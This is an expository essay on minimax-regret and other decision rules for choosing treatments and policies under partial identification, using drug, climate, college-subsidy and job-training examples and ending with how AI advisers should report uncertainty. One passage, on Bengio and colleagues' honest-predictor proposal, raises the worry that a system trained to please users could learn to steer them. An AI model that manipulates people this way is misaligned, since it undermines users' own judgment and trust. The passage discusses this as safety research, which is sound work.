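Manski's other example is a drug for a chronic disease of old age. It costs $5,000 per patient, and its benefits appear over 20 years. The planner assumes that the drug never harms patients and can improve their quality of life by only a limited amount each year. If society values a year of healthy life at $20,000, the drug is worth its cost. Under the rule, the planner gives it to between 82% and 93% of patients until year 12, and then to everyone.

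If the value is $10,000, the drug isn't worth its cost, but the planner learns this only in year 18. Until year 15, more than half of each year's patients receive it. The average loss per recipient is only about $2,100, because the assumptions already excluded large losses. Still, a planner who uses this rule must be willing to provide a treatment for years before knowing whether it is worthwhile.

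The rule minimises the largest regret for each year's patients separately, so it never gives them worse expected care to benefit later patients. However, Manski notes that it may not minimise the largest regret for all years together.

Assigning all American patients to treatments by lottery would require a radically different health system, so Manski also suggests a more modest version. Companies would run longer final-stage trials that measured outcomes such as heart attacks and length of life. In the meantime, the FDA would license each company to sell a limited quantity of its drug for a limited time. An expert board would estimate the range of possible benefits, and the FDA would adjust the limit as results arrived. Doctors, patients and insurers would still decide who took the drug, so the sales records would have the same problem of missing counterfactual outcomes as the hospital's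 records, and only the trial would avoid it.

The proposal is meant for cases in which the evidence allows for both benefit and harm. A post on the blog Healthcare Economist overlooks this when it objects that limiting the sale of a beneficial drug is hard to justify, and that the FDA should not allow any sale of a drug that might be harmful. It is harder to answer the post's other objection, that longer trials would make drug development more expensive and companies might develop fewer drugs. Manski suggests that early sales would make longer trials acceptable to companies, but he leaves the effect on innovation open.

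The FDA uses statistical test results when deciding whether to approve a drug, but it has resisted formal decision analysis. In 2012 Congress required it to adopt a structured way of weighing benefits and risks. In its response, which Manski quotes, the agency rejected numerical weights because they involve judgments "that are at best debatable and at worst arbitrary". That is true of many choices of welfare function. But a regulator who makes a yes-or-no decision without such weights still balances benefits against risks, and outsiders find it harder to see how.

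### Climate policy with rival models

Governments that set climate policy must weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Several dozen research groups run climate models, and the forecasts differ because the models represent physical processes differently. No model has proved best, and a model that matches past climate well may still forecast the future poorly.

Researchers usually average the models' forecasts. The average often has a smaller error than a typical model, but Manski explains that this can follow from algebra. Suppose two models predict warming of 2 and 4 degrees and the truth is 3.5. Their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25, while the squared error of the averaged forecast is 0.25. The averaged forecast's squared error can never exceed the average of the models' squared errors, whatever the truth is, so its smaller error doesn't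 show that 3 degrees is a safe basis for policy.

In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) treat disagreement among climate models as an identification problem. They regard each credible model as a possible state of nature and give the models no weights. They use a simple integrated assessment model, which links emissions and warming to economic costs, to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

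An invented example with two climate models shows how the method works. The figures are the total cost of emissions cuts and climate damage, as a percentage of national income.

| Policy | Cost if the low-warming model is right | Cost if the high-warming model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cuts | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Medium cuts | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep cuts | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Minimax regret picks medium cuts, which are never more than 3 points worse than the best policy. Maximin picks deep cuts, because their highest cost, 9, is lower than that of any other policy. Expected welfare picks medium cuts if the two models are equally likely to be right, but small cuts if the low-warming model has a 75% chance of being right. A government that uses minimax regret does not have to settle the argument about those chances.

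Moderate emissions cuts limit the loss whichever climate model is right, just as dividing patients between treatments limits the loss whichever treatment is better. The planet cannot be divided this way, so the compromise has to be a single intermediate policy.

Someone who avoids weighting the models still has to judge which ones to include. Studies that combine models usually take them from whichever groups choose to participate. If a group joined with a model that predicted much greater warming, it could change the maximum regret of every policy, even if other researchers thought the model implausible. In a weighted average, a small weight would give that model little influence. If all the models omit the same process, the true state may not be among those considered.

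The discount rate, which determines how much less a future cost counts than the same cost today, raises a similar difficulty. People disagree about it partly for ethical reasons, and a small change in the rate can have a large effect because much of the damage from warming lies far in the future. *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2023) includes a lecture on applying minimax regret to uncertainty about both the climate models and the discount rate. Treating an ethical disagreement as a set of possible states lets a government look for a policy that performs tolerably under each view. But this assumes that losses calculated with different discount rates are comparable, which people who disagree about what we owe future generations may not accept.

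## Choosing from a finite sample

The comparison of maximin, minimax regret and expected welfare treated the hospital's bounds as exact, but with only 1,000 records, sampling error could change the choice. Wald's 1950 book deals with this by judging decision rules rather than single choices. A decision rule specifies an action for every possible dataset. The decision maker commits to a rule and asks how well it would do on average in each state of nature.

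### Expected regret

The first case has no identification problem. The hospital assigns 500 patients to A and 500 to B by lottery, follows all of them, and expects future patients to be similar. Of these patients, 300 survive on A (60%) and 325 on B (65%). The estimated survival rate is 5 percentage points higher on B, with a standard error of about 3.1 points.

The simplest rule picks whichever treatment did better in the trial. With two treatments, its expected regret in any state is

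expected regret = probability of choosing the worse treatment × welfare lost by choosing it

If B's true lead is 2 points, a trial of this size would still put A ahead 26% of the time, so the expected regret is 0.26 × 2, or about half a point of survival. If B's true lead is 10 points, choosing A loses five times as much survival, but the trial would put A ahead less than once in 1,000 times. Expected regret therefore peaks at a moderate true difference, about 0.75 standard errors, where it is 0.17 standard errors, or again about half a point.

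In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) traces the modern use of this approach to a 2004 paper by Manski. Manski studied rules that pick the treatment with the best trial results, either for everyone or separately within groups of similar patients. He derived an upper bound on the largest expected regret of such rules and used it to work out how large a trial must be before choosing separately for each group is sure to be worthwhile.

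The guarantee covers the procedure, so a good rule can still give a bad recommendation after an unlucky sample. Opocher suggests thinking of the largest expected regret as a compensation fund, the most a policymaker should expect to pay to compensate everyone who got the wrong treatment for what they lost.

### Significance tests

Opocher found at least one recommendation in about 70% of the empirical papers that American Economic Association journals published between 2015 and 2025. Researchers often test an estimate for statistical significance before basing a recommendation on it. Under this test, if A is the standard treatment, the hospital would adopt B only if B's estimated lead exceeded 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points. With a lead of 5 points, it would keep using A even though more patients survived on B.

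Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov argued in 2016 that hypothesis tests are a poor way to choose treatments. Trial designers conventionally accept a 5% chance of adopting a useless treatment and a 10% or 20% chance of missing a useful one, but these figures are not based on patients' welfare. Tests also don't account for how serious a mistake would be, and the standard form is poorly suited to choosing among more than two treatments.

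The table compares the two rules for a standard error of 3.1 points.

| B's true lead (points) | Chance of error, picking the better performer | Expected regret (points) | Chance of error, requiring significance | Expected regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5% | 0.27 | under 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.52 | 91% | 1.81 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.27 | 64% | 3.18 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.01 | 10% | 1.03 |

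The largest expected regret is about 0.5 points for the first rule and 3.2 points for the test, six times as much. The test protects very well against adopting a worse treatment but badly against missing a better one. Its largest expected regret from missing a better treatment is about 280 times that from adopting a worse one.

Some preference for A may be reasonable, since B could have side effects that a trial of 1,000 patients would miss. But the hospital can include that risk in its measure of welfare. If it thinks the risk is as bad as losing 2 points of survival, it should adopt B when the estimated lead exceeds 2 points. A regulator has another reason to be strict, which is to discourage companies from submitting drugs that probably don't work. Neither reason justifies a threshold of 1.96 standard errors in particular.

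### Sampling error and an identification problem together

Now suppose the trial enrolled volunteers, who may respond differently from the hospital's other patients. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, model each kind of uncertainty with one number. The trial estimates μ, the treatment's effect on the people it studied, with standard error σ. The effect on future patients lies between μ − k and μ + k. A larger trial reduces σ but leaves k unchanged.

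The rule that minimises the largest expected regret depends on how k compares with σ. If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the decision maker should treat everyone when the estimate is positive and no one when it is negative, exactly as if k were zero. If k is larger, the decision maker should randomise when the estimate is near zero:

probability of treatment = (estimate + k\*) ÷ 2k\*, for estimates between −k\* and k\*

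Below that range nobody gets the treatment, and above it everybody does. The number k\* is a little smaller than k and solves

k\*/(2k) − 1/2 + Φ(−k\*/σ) = 0

where Φ again gives probabilities for a standard normal variable. Let σ be 1 and k be 2. Then k\* is about 1.88, because 0.47 − 0.50 + 0.03 = 0. An estimate of 1 leads to a treatment probability of 2.88 ÷ 3.76, or about 0.77. If there were no sampling error, the bounds would be −1 and 3, and the formula for dividing patients under exact bounds would give 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. An estimate of 1.9 leads to treatment for everyone, even though the estimated bounds, −0.1 and 3.9, still include zero.

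A small identification problem has no influence on the choice because of where the simple rule of following the estimate's sign does worst. When the treatment helps, the loss from withholding it is greatest, for a given μ, if the true effect is μ + k. The estimate is negative with probability Φ(−μ/σ), so the expected regret is (μ + k) × Φ(−μ/σ).

When k is zero, the expected regret is largest at μ = 0.75σ. The evidence there points the right way, but only weakly, and a rule that followed it less closely would make more mistakes. As k grows, the worst state moves towards μ = 0. It reaches μ = 0 when k = σ√(π/2), because the slope of the expected regret there, 1/2 − k/(σ√(2π)), is then zero. For any larger k, the worst state has a negative μ and a positive true effect, so the trial points the wrong way. Randomising then limits the damage because it follows the evidence less closely.

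Ignoring k is safe when choosing a rule, but not when assessing its possible loss. With σ = 1, raising k from 0 to 1 leaves the best rule unchanged but triples its largest expected regret, from 0.17 to 0.51. An adviser who reports only the recommendation would hide this increase.

More data can also make a given k matter more. In the trial with 500 patients on each treatment, the hospital can ignore any k up to nearly 4 points. With 50,000 on each treatment, the limit falls to about 0.4 points, so a 2-point doubt about volunteers could affect the choice in the large trial but not in the small one.

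The model assumes a normally distributed estimate with a known standard error, which real data only approximate. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) justify the model for large samples in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*. Ordinary large-sample theory keeps k fixed while σ shrinks to zero, which removes the trade-off between the two, so they let both shrink at the same rate. When a dataset is so large that only identification matters, they recommend applying the rule for exact bounds to the estimated ones.

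### College subsidies in Colombia

Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to a Colombian programme that subsidised college for students with high test scores and little family wealth. The government later raised the test-score cutoff. They ask whether a policymaker with only the earlier data should have raised it.

Each subsidy costs $12,234, and an extra student in college is worth $59,744, according to an earlier cost-benefit analysis. At the cutoff, the estimates imply that a subsidy raises the chance of attending college by about 31 percentage points, which is worth about $18,570. Raising the cutoff would therefore lose about $6,340 for each student excluded, with a standard error of about $1,110.

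That estimate comes from comparing students just above and just below the cutoff. A higher cutoff would also exclude students further above it, who might respond differently. Qiu and Stoye assume that the effect of a subsidy changes by at most a fixed amount for each point of the test score, and they try limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015 (half a percentage point to one and a half). The average distance from the old cutoff of the students who would lose the subsidy then determines k. The table shows the recommended probability of raising the cutoff, with k in brackets. (A column heading in the paper's own table reads 0.15 where 0.01 is meant.)

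| Rise in the cutoff | Limit 0.005 | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0% ($974) | 0% ($1,947) | 0% ($2,921) |
| 32 points | 0% ($3,604) | 6% ($7,208) | 21% ($10,811) |
| 38 points | 0% ($4,079) | 11% ($8,158) | 24% ($12,237) |

Only the first k is below 1.25 standard errors, or about $1,400. In four other cases, the rule still rejects the change outright because the estimate is far enough below zero. Where the rule randomises, the evidence still leans against the change. With the loosest limit and the largest rise in the cutoff, the effect could range from a loss of about $18,600 per excluded student to a gain of about $5,900.

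The three limits are ad hoc, as Qiu and Stoye admit, but even the smallest exceeds a rough guess based on how the estimated effect varies along part of the eligibility boundary. Qiu and Stoye also treat the distribution of scores and wealth as known and the estimate as exactly normal. The advice not to raise the cutoff by 8 points looks robust to these choices, but the difference between 11% and 24% for the largest rise depends on a number nobody has measured.

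### What the standard criteria can settle

In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026), Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye prove three results about a broad class of such problems. All three make it harder to name a single best rule.

The first concerns admissibility. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some state. When the data identify the better treatment, this requirement eliminates many rules. For a single normal estimate, Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin showed in 1956 that it leaves only rules that treat when the estimate exceeds some threshold. Under partial identification, it eliminates no rules. For example, a rule that treats only when the estimate rounds to an even number is admissible.

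To see why, take a value of μ for which the true effect could be positive or negative, with the data looking the same in both cases. If a rival rule treats more often than the original at that μ, it does worse when the effect is negative, and if it treats less often, it does worse when the effect is positive. A rival that never does worse must therefore treat as often as the original, on average, at every such μ. For normal estimates, only the original rule meets that condition.

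A coin flip is admissible only because a normally distributed estimate can, with minute probability, be wildly wrong. If errors could never exceed 1 and k were also 1, an estimate above 2 would prove the effect positive. A rule that treated everyone when the estimate was above 2, no one when it was below −2, and half in between would then beat the coin flip. Admissibility is too weak a standard to be a reason for adopting a rule.

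The second result is that maximin makes no use of the data. Suppose the welfare of the existing treatment is known. A rule that never adopts the new treatment guarantees that welfare. Any rule that sometimes adopts the new treatment does worse in some state where it is harmful, because the rule still adopts it there with positive probability. Maximin therefore keeps the existing treatment whatever the trial finds. If both treatments are uncertain and could be arbitrarily bad, every rule typically has the same worst case, so maximin cannot choose between them. The hospital got a usable answer from maximin earlier only because it applied the criterion after seeing its records, to one fixed pair of ranges.

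Third, many rules may share the lowest possible maximum expected regret. When k exceeds 1.25σ, one of them is the rule with the range from −k\* to k\*. Another sets the treatment probability at Φ(estimate ÷ √(2k²/π − σ²)), a smooth curve that never reaches 0 or 1. The table compares these two rules with the rule of following the estimate's sign, for σ = 1 and k = 2.

| Estimate | Follow the sign | Randomise between −k\* and k\* | Smooth curve |
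|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 63% | 66% |
| 1 | 100% | 77% | 79% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Largest expected regret | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both randomising rules have their largest expected regret when μ is zero and the true effect is 2 or −2. Each rule then treats half the time on average, so its expected regret is half of 2, or 1. No rule can have a smaller maximum, because the data can't distinguish between the two effects when μ is zero. Any mixture of the two rules has the same maximum regret, so infinitely many rules minimise it.

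### Getting one answer

A decision maker who wants a single recommendation needs a second criterion. Montiel Olea and colleagues propose choosing, from the rules that minimise worst-case regret, the one that randomises least, because officials dislike treating similar people differently. Among rules that rise with the estimate, treat positive and negative estimates symmetrically and change fastest near zero, exactly one randomises over the narrowest range of estimates, which runs from −k\* to k\*. For a wide range of k and σ, this rule also has a lower worst-case regret than the smooth curve at each value of μ.

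Some institutions cannot randomise. If they simply follow the sign, their largest expected regret is 5% above the minimum when k is 2σ, 26% above when k is 4σ and 59% above when k is 10σ. A hospital that refuses to hold a lottery therefore gives up little when k is 2σ.

Two advisers, human or AI, could therefore use the same data, k and criterion and still recommend different shares without either making a mistake. So an adviser should name the rule as well as the criterion.

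The least-randomising rule also gives a breakdown point suited to decisions, which is the largest k at which the rule still gives everyone the apparently better treatment. For the trial in which B led by 5 points with a standard error of 3.1, this is about 5.6 points. The estimated bounds start to include zero when k is 5 points, and the usual 95% confidence interval includes zero even when k is zero. A doctor should therefore be told that the trial does not establish B's superiority, but that B remains the choice unless the effect on future patients could differ from the effect on trial participants by more than 5.6 points.

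The criterion can lead to awkward choices when there are several studies. In an example from Montiel Olea and colleagues, with figures based on an earlier application, a country considers a policy that two others have tried. The first is slightly more similar to it (a distance of 7.5, against 7.9 for the second), but its estimate is less precise (a standard error of 3.9, against 2.4). The effect may differ between countries by up to 2.5 for each unit of distance, so k is 18.75 for the first country and 19.75 for the second. The least-randomising rule uses only the first country's estimate, because the worst case depends mostly on k, which is smaller for that country. Many analysts would be reluctant to discard the more precise study over so small a difference in similarity, but they would have to explain which other criterion justified keeping it.

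### Rules that depend on the patient

The effect of a treatment may vary with age, severity or other characteristics. An analyst can compute separate bounds for each kind of patient and look for a rule for assigning treatments. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2021) develops a method for cases in which the rule must be simple, such as a single age cutoff.

Suppose the hospital has three equally large age groups and the following bounds on the effect of B over A, in points of survival.

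| Age | Effect of B | Largest regret if the group gets A | Largest regret if it gets B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | +10 to +20 | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| 50 to 70 | −30 to +20 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Over 70 | −5 to +25 | 25 | 5 | +20 |

A group's score is the amount by which B reduces the group's largest regret. When zero lies between the bounds, the score is their sum, so it has the same sign as their midpoint. When both bounds are positive, the score is the upper bound. The best rule gives B to the set of patients with the highest total score.

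If the hospital can treat each group separately, it gives B to the youngest and the oldest. If the rule must instead give B to everyone below some age, giving B only to the under-50s scores 20, giving it to everyone up to 70 scores 10, and giving it to everyone scores 30. The hospital should therefore give everyone B, even though A has the smaller maximum regret for the middle group. This calculation requires that each group's effect can take any value within its bounds, regardless of the effects in the other groups. An assumption that links the groups, such as that B helps more as patients get older, would make it invalid.

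With real data, the analyst must first estimate the bounds. D'Adamo splits the data into ten parts and calculates the scores in each part using bounds estimated from the other nine, so no person's outcome affects their own bounds. A correction then makes the scores less sensitive to errors in those estimates. It cannot remove errors about whether a bound is above or below zero, because the formula for the score changes at zero. The method therefore needs more data when many people have bounds close to zero.

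D'Adamo applied the method to an American job-training experiment with 9,223 adult applicants. The programme offered training to a random two-thirds of them, but about 23% of all applicants did not follow their assignment. The outcome was earnings over the next 30 months, less $1,216 for the cost of training. The rule could use cutoffs for education and previous annual earnings.

Maximin assigned training to no one. Minimax regret assigned it to people with less than 15 years of education and previous earnings below $39,952, who made up 96% of applicants. For comparison, D'Adamo estimated the effect on compliers and assumed that it held for everyone with the same education and earnings. The resulting rule had the same education cutoff but assigned training only to people who had earned more than $200, or 64% of applicants. It differed from minimax regret for 32% of applicants, because many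 had earned little or nothing.

The 96% depends a good deal on the range of earnings assumed for people who were offered training but did not take it, about a third of those offered. The bounds allow their earnings after training to be anything from $0 to $59,640. Because the score depends on the midpoint, the rule in effect assumes they would earn $29,820, which makes training look very valuable for people who usually earn much less. D'Adamo set the ceiling at the 97.5th percentile of applicants' earnings. Using the highest recorded figure, $155,760, would have raised the assumed earnings to $77,880 and made training look better still. The hospital's midpoint rule also tended to favour a treatment because little was known about it.

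Other methods differ mainly in what they compare a new rule with. In 2018, Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou measured regret against an existing policy instead of the best possible one, and assumed a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors could have affected who received treatment. D'Adamo shows that, with separate bounds for each kind of patient, this approach changes a patient's treatment only when the bounds show that the change would help. It suits medicine, where there is usually a standard of care, but the result depends on the analyst's choice of baseline. If the baseline is to treat no one, the method recommends treatment only for patients whose lower bound on the benefit of treatment is above zero.

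Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues studied a related problem in which the existing policy is a fixed formula. They applied their method to a scoring system that advises American judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Because the formula gives everyone with the same characteristics the same recommendation, the data never show what a different recommendation would have done for them. The method bounds these missing outcomes by assuming a limit on how sharply outcomes can change between similar people, then searches for a better formula while limiting the chance of choosing a worse one.

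Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, applies the formula for dividing patients to each patient's own bounds, so someone with bounds of −10 and +30 points has a 75% chance of getting the treatment. Cui also suggests asking patients about their attitude to risk, since two people with the same bounds may reasonably want different criteria.

Cui warns that personalised recommendations can be worse than giving everyone the same one. In an invented example, a treatment raises everyone's chance of success by 20 points. The analyst worries about unrecorded differences between patients, so they use an instrumental variable to compute bounds on the effect. These are about −29 to +31 points for one half of the population and −30.2 to +29.8 for the other. An analyst who used minimax regret without randomisation would treat the first half but not the second. The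 bounds for the whole population are about −29.8 to +30.2, so an analyst who ignored the distinction between the halves would correctly treat everyone.

The example is less paradoxical than it first appears because all three midpoints are within a point of zero. A tiny difference therefore determines the choice, and the randomised rule would treat about half of each group. An adviser who used those bounds to firmly recommend treatment for one patient and advise against it for another would convey a distinction that the data barely support. Cui recommends running a conventional analysis first and using the bounds to check or improve its answer.

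### Using many priors

Under partial identification, a Bayesian's prior has a part that the data can never correct. Robust Bayes methods use a single prior for what the data can reveal and allow every possible prior for the rest. The decision maker then minimises the largest expected regret over those priors.

With one prior, it makes no difference whether the decision maker plans before seeing the data or decides afterwards. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a set of priors, the timing usually matters. The paper's model uses a deliberately simple prior. Suppose, for example, that μ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, σ is 1 and k is 2. The true effect is then between −3 and 1 if μ is −1, and between −1 and 3 if μ is 1.

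A decision maker who waits for the data and sees a positive estimate thinks μ = 1 more likely. For the bounds −1 and 3, the best treatment probability is 75%. The decision maker therefore treats with probability 75% after any positive estimate and 25% after any negative one.

Someone who plans in advance wants the treatment probability to average 75% whenever μ is 1. But the estimate will be negative 16% of the time, so the plan must treat with a probability above 75% after a positive estimate to compensate. One of the infinitely many such plans treats with probability 87% after a positive estimate and 13% after a negative one. Judged in advance, this plan's largest expected regret is 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the person who waits.

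The appropriate approach depends on the decision. A regulator writing a rule for many future trials has reason to plan in advance, while a doctor with one dataset and one patient may care only about what to do now. Both approaches can call for randomisation, so evaluating regret after seeing the data does not remove the need for it.

### Computing minimax rules

Theorists usually find minimax-regret rules by treating the problem as a game. The decision maker picks a rule, and an opponent picks the state of nature, or a lottery over states, that makes the rule's expected regret as large as possible. If neither side can gain by changing its choice, the rule is minimax-regret. Researchers typically guess a pair of choices and then verify that it meets this condition, which works for simple problems like the model with k and σ. No known algorithm finds minimax rules quickly in general.

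Qiu and Stoye describe two recent attempts to automate the search. Patrik Guggenberger and Jiaqi Huang reduce the game to finite lists of rules and states, then let simulated players repeatedly respond to each other's past choices. A group that includes Qiu and Stoye makes only the list of rules finite. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the state in which the current mixture of rules does worst and shifts weight towards rules that do better there. It also computes how far the result could be from the true minimum, and on the k and σ problem it closely reproduces the known solution. But it needs a fast way to find the worst state, and nobody has yet shown that either method works on much harder problems.

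Minimax regret can fail to rank treatment rules, and a better algorithm cannot fix that. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, study a decision maker who cares about a particular point in the distribution of outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. In a trial of two treatments with outcomes between 0 and 1, they prove that every rule, including those that ignore the data, has the same maximum regret. This happens because a median can jump, not because of an identification problem. If each patient either survives (1) or dies (0), the median is 0 when 49% survive and 1 when 51% do, and no trial of ordinary size can reliably tell the two populations apart. If the median outcome on the existing treatment is known to be 0.7, the only minimax-regret rule is never to adopt the new one, whatever the trial results.

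## Should an AI adviser report a probability, an interval or a guaranteed recommendation?

An AI adviser that has read the hospital's 1,000 records could answer in three ways. It could give the probability of survival on each treatment, 60% for A and 80% for B. It could give an interval for the effect of B over A, from −48 to +52 percentage points. Or it could recommend a treatment with a limit on the loss: "Give A, and at most 61% of patients will die." The probabilities favor B and the recommendation is A, while with the interval the choice depends on the hospital's criterion.

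### The case for one probability

A decision maker who maximises expected welfare and has to choose once needs only the average probability. Suppose a doctor thinks a drug's survival rate is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. The next patient's chance of survival is then 60%, the same as if the doctor knew the rate was 60%, so the doctor should prefer this drug to one with a known rate of 55%.

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, applied this reasoning to health care spending. Health economists often value a treatment by multiplying its effect by the amount society will pay per unit of effect, then subtracting its cost. According to *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, the choice between treatments should depend only on the average of this value, whether or not the difference between them is statistically significant.

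Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a statistician who must take one of two buses to catch a train. Past journeys suggest that one bus arrives in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the statistician has to board one of them and should take the one with the higher estimate.

Vickers and colleagues likewise argue that uncertainty about software that predicts disease should determine what to study next, but should not delay the choice of whether to use it. In an invented study of 600 men, a model chooses who should have a prostate biopsy. Compared with a biopsy for everyone, it spares a net 9 men in 100 the procedure, after subtracting for the cancers it misses. To show a statistically significant benefit for men who want a biopsy when their risk is at least 10%, researchers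 would need a sample four or five times larger. For men with a 5% threshold, even 250,000 patients would probably be too few. Meanwhile, doctors would go on doing unnecessary biopsies.

One probability can also serve people with different values. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) restate the known result that, for anyone who maximises expected welfare, no rule for turning calibrated forecasts into actions does better on average than acting as if each forecast were true. A patient who wants treatment if the risk is at least 5% and another whose threshold is 20% can therefore use the same forecast.

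One can also score a probability against the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.25 for a forecast of 90%. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

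Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add a safety reason for separating prediction from the choice of action. They worry that a system trained to bring about good results, or to please its users, could learn to steer people. Their proposed predictor answers each question with one probability, an estimate of the probability a Bayesian would assign after seeing the training data. Its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses an answer. Separate code releases the number, or withholds it when the predicted risk of harm is too high. The choice of action, and the values behind it, stay outside the predictor. An interval would allow the same separation, but a recommendation would not, because the adviser has to apply some measure of loss to recommend an action.

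### Forecasts that resolve

AI systems now have a good record on forecasting questions whose answers later become known. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so a user needs to know which bots are good.

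Other comparisons give similar results. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled people on its benchmark. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

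Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These forecasts are hard to score because, if the Democrats win, nobody sees what the market would have done had they lost. Even two accurate conditional probabilities would not give the effect of the victory, because a weak economy could both help the Democrats win and make a crash more likely. The hospital has the same difficulty because its doctors' reasons for choosing B may also affect survival.

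### Outcomes that never occur

An adviser that forecasts 60% for patients who take A and 80% for those who take B is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. But those records are consistent with any effect of B over A from −48 to +52 percentage points, and the forecasts get the same score whichever effect is true.

Calibration therefore can't show which treatment is better. It is also a weak test of predictions about the outcomes that did occur. An adviser who gave every patient a 66% chance of survival, whichever treatment they took, would be calibrated too, since 660 of the 1,000 survived.

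Testing the adviser on randomised trials could strengthen the case for single probabilities. Before each trial reports, the adviser would forecast the difference between the treatments, and the result would show how far off it was. If its forecasts were right on average over hundreds of trials, its estimate that B saves 20 points more than A would have support from outside the hospital's records. Such a record would be worth collecting, but the hospital would still have to assume that its question resembles the ones researchers chose to test. It could state that assumption as a limit on the forecast's error. If it assumes the forecast is wrong by at most 10 points, B is better by 10 to 30 points.

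Without such evidence, the adviser's probability for a counterfactual outcome depends on its prior. Many AI researchers favour priors that give simpler hypotheses more weight. Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and that nobody has shown that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, though they accept that simplicity can matter for computation. They also discuss a defence of simplicity from statistical learning theory that does not assume the truth is simple, but it concerns how well a model predicts further data from the same source. A model's accuracy on new records from the hospital therefore gives no reason to prefer an effect of +20 points to one of −48.

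Bengio and colleagues accept that an honest predictor can be wrong because of a bad prior or too little data, and they exclude such mistakes from their safety argument. An interval would show the hospital how much the answer depends on the prior.

Manski gives two more reasons for reporting intervals. Scientists who want people to trust their findings should also admit what they don't know, and people who disagree about strong assumptions can often agree on what follows from weak ones. If two advisers reported the same bounds, the hospital would avoid the confident but contradictory answers that different priors can produce.

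### When the format changes the choice

A patient may develop a complication that a drug can prevent. The patient wants the drug if the risk is at least 15%, a cutoff doctors call the treatment threshold. If an adviser reports a risk of 12%, the patient does not take the drug.

Now suppose the adviser reports a risk between 4% and 30%. The welfare lost by a wrong choice is proportional to the distance between the true risk and the threshold. The patient could therefore lose up to 15 units of welfare by refusing the drug, if the risk is 30%, and up to 11 by taking it, if the risk is 4%. A patient who wants to minimize maximum regret takes the drug.

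The same adviser could report a patient's risk as 12% or as a range from 4% to 30%, and the patient needs to know what the 12% is based on. If it is the average of well-supported beliefs about the risk, the patient has a good reason to act on it and ignore the range, as with the average risk in Riley and colleagues' prostate example. If the data can't distinguish between risks of 4% and 30%, the 12% comes from an assumption, and someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to prefer 12% to 17%.

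The format often makes no difference. A range of 4% to 13% is entirely below the threshold, so the patient refuses the drug under any of the criteria. An AI adviser given the threshold could report one probability and add a warning only when the range crosses the threshold.

Decision analysts already do something similar when they report a tipping point, the value at which the best choice changes. Vickers and colleagues describe a study of steroids for pregnant women who had a respiratory infection and were at risk of giving birth early. The estimated risk of intensive care with steroids was 22%, and steroids would have been the worse choice only if that risk had reached 32%.

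### Imprecise probabilities

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether degrees of belief should always be exact numbers. An imprecise probability is a set or range of probabilities, used when a single number would be too precise. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, rejects imprecise probabilities but illustrates their appeal with an example. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and giving a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest.

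The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory, held that probabilities should be imprecise when there is little information. On both views, even a superhuman reasoner with the same evidence about the bag would be wrong to settle on 54%, because the imprecision comes from the evidence and not from a shortage of computing power.

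Elga replies that there is no acceptable rule for acting on such beliefs. In his example, a person who cares only about money gives rain tomorrow a probability of 10% to 80% and is about to be offered two bets, one right after the other.

| Choice | Gain if it rains | Gain if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Reject both bets | $0 | $0 |
| Accept only bet A | −$10 | $15 |
| Accept only bet B | $15 | −$10 |
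| Accept both bets | $5 | $5 |

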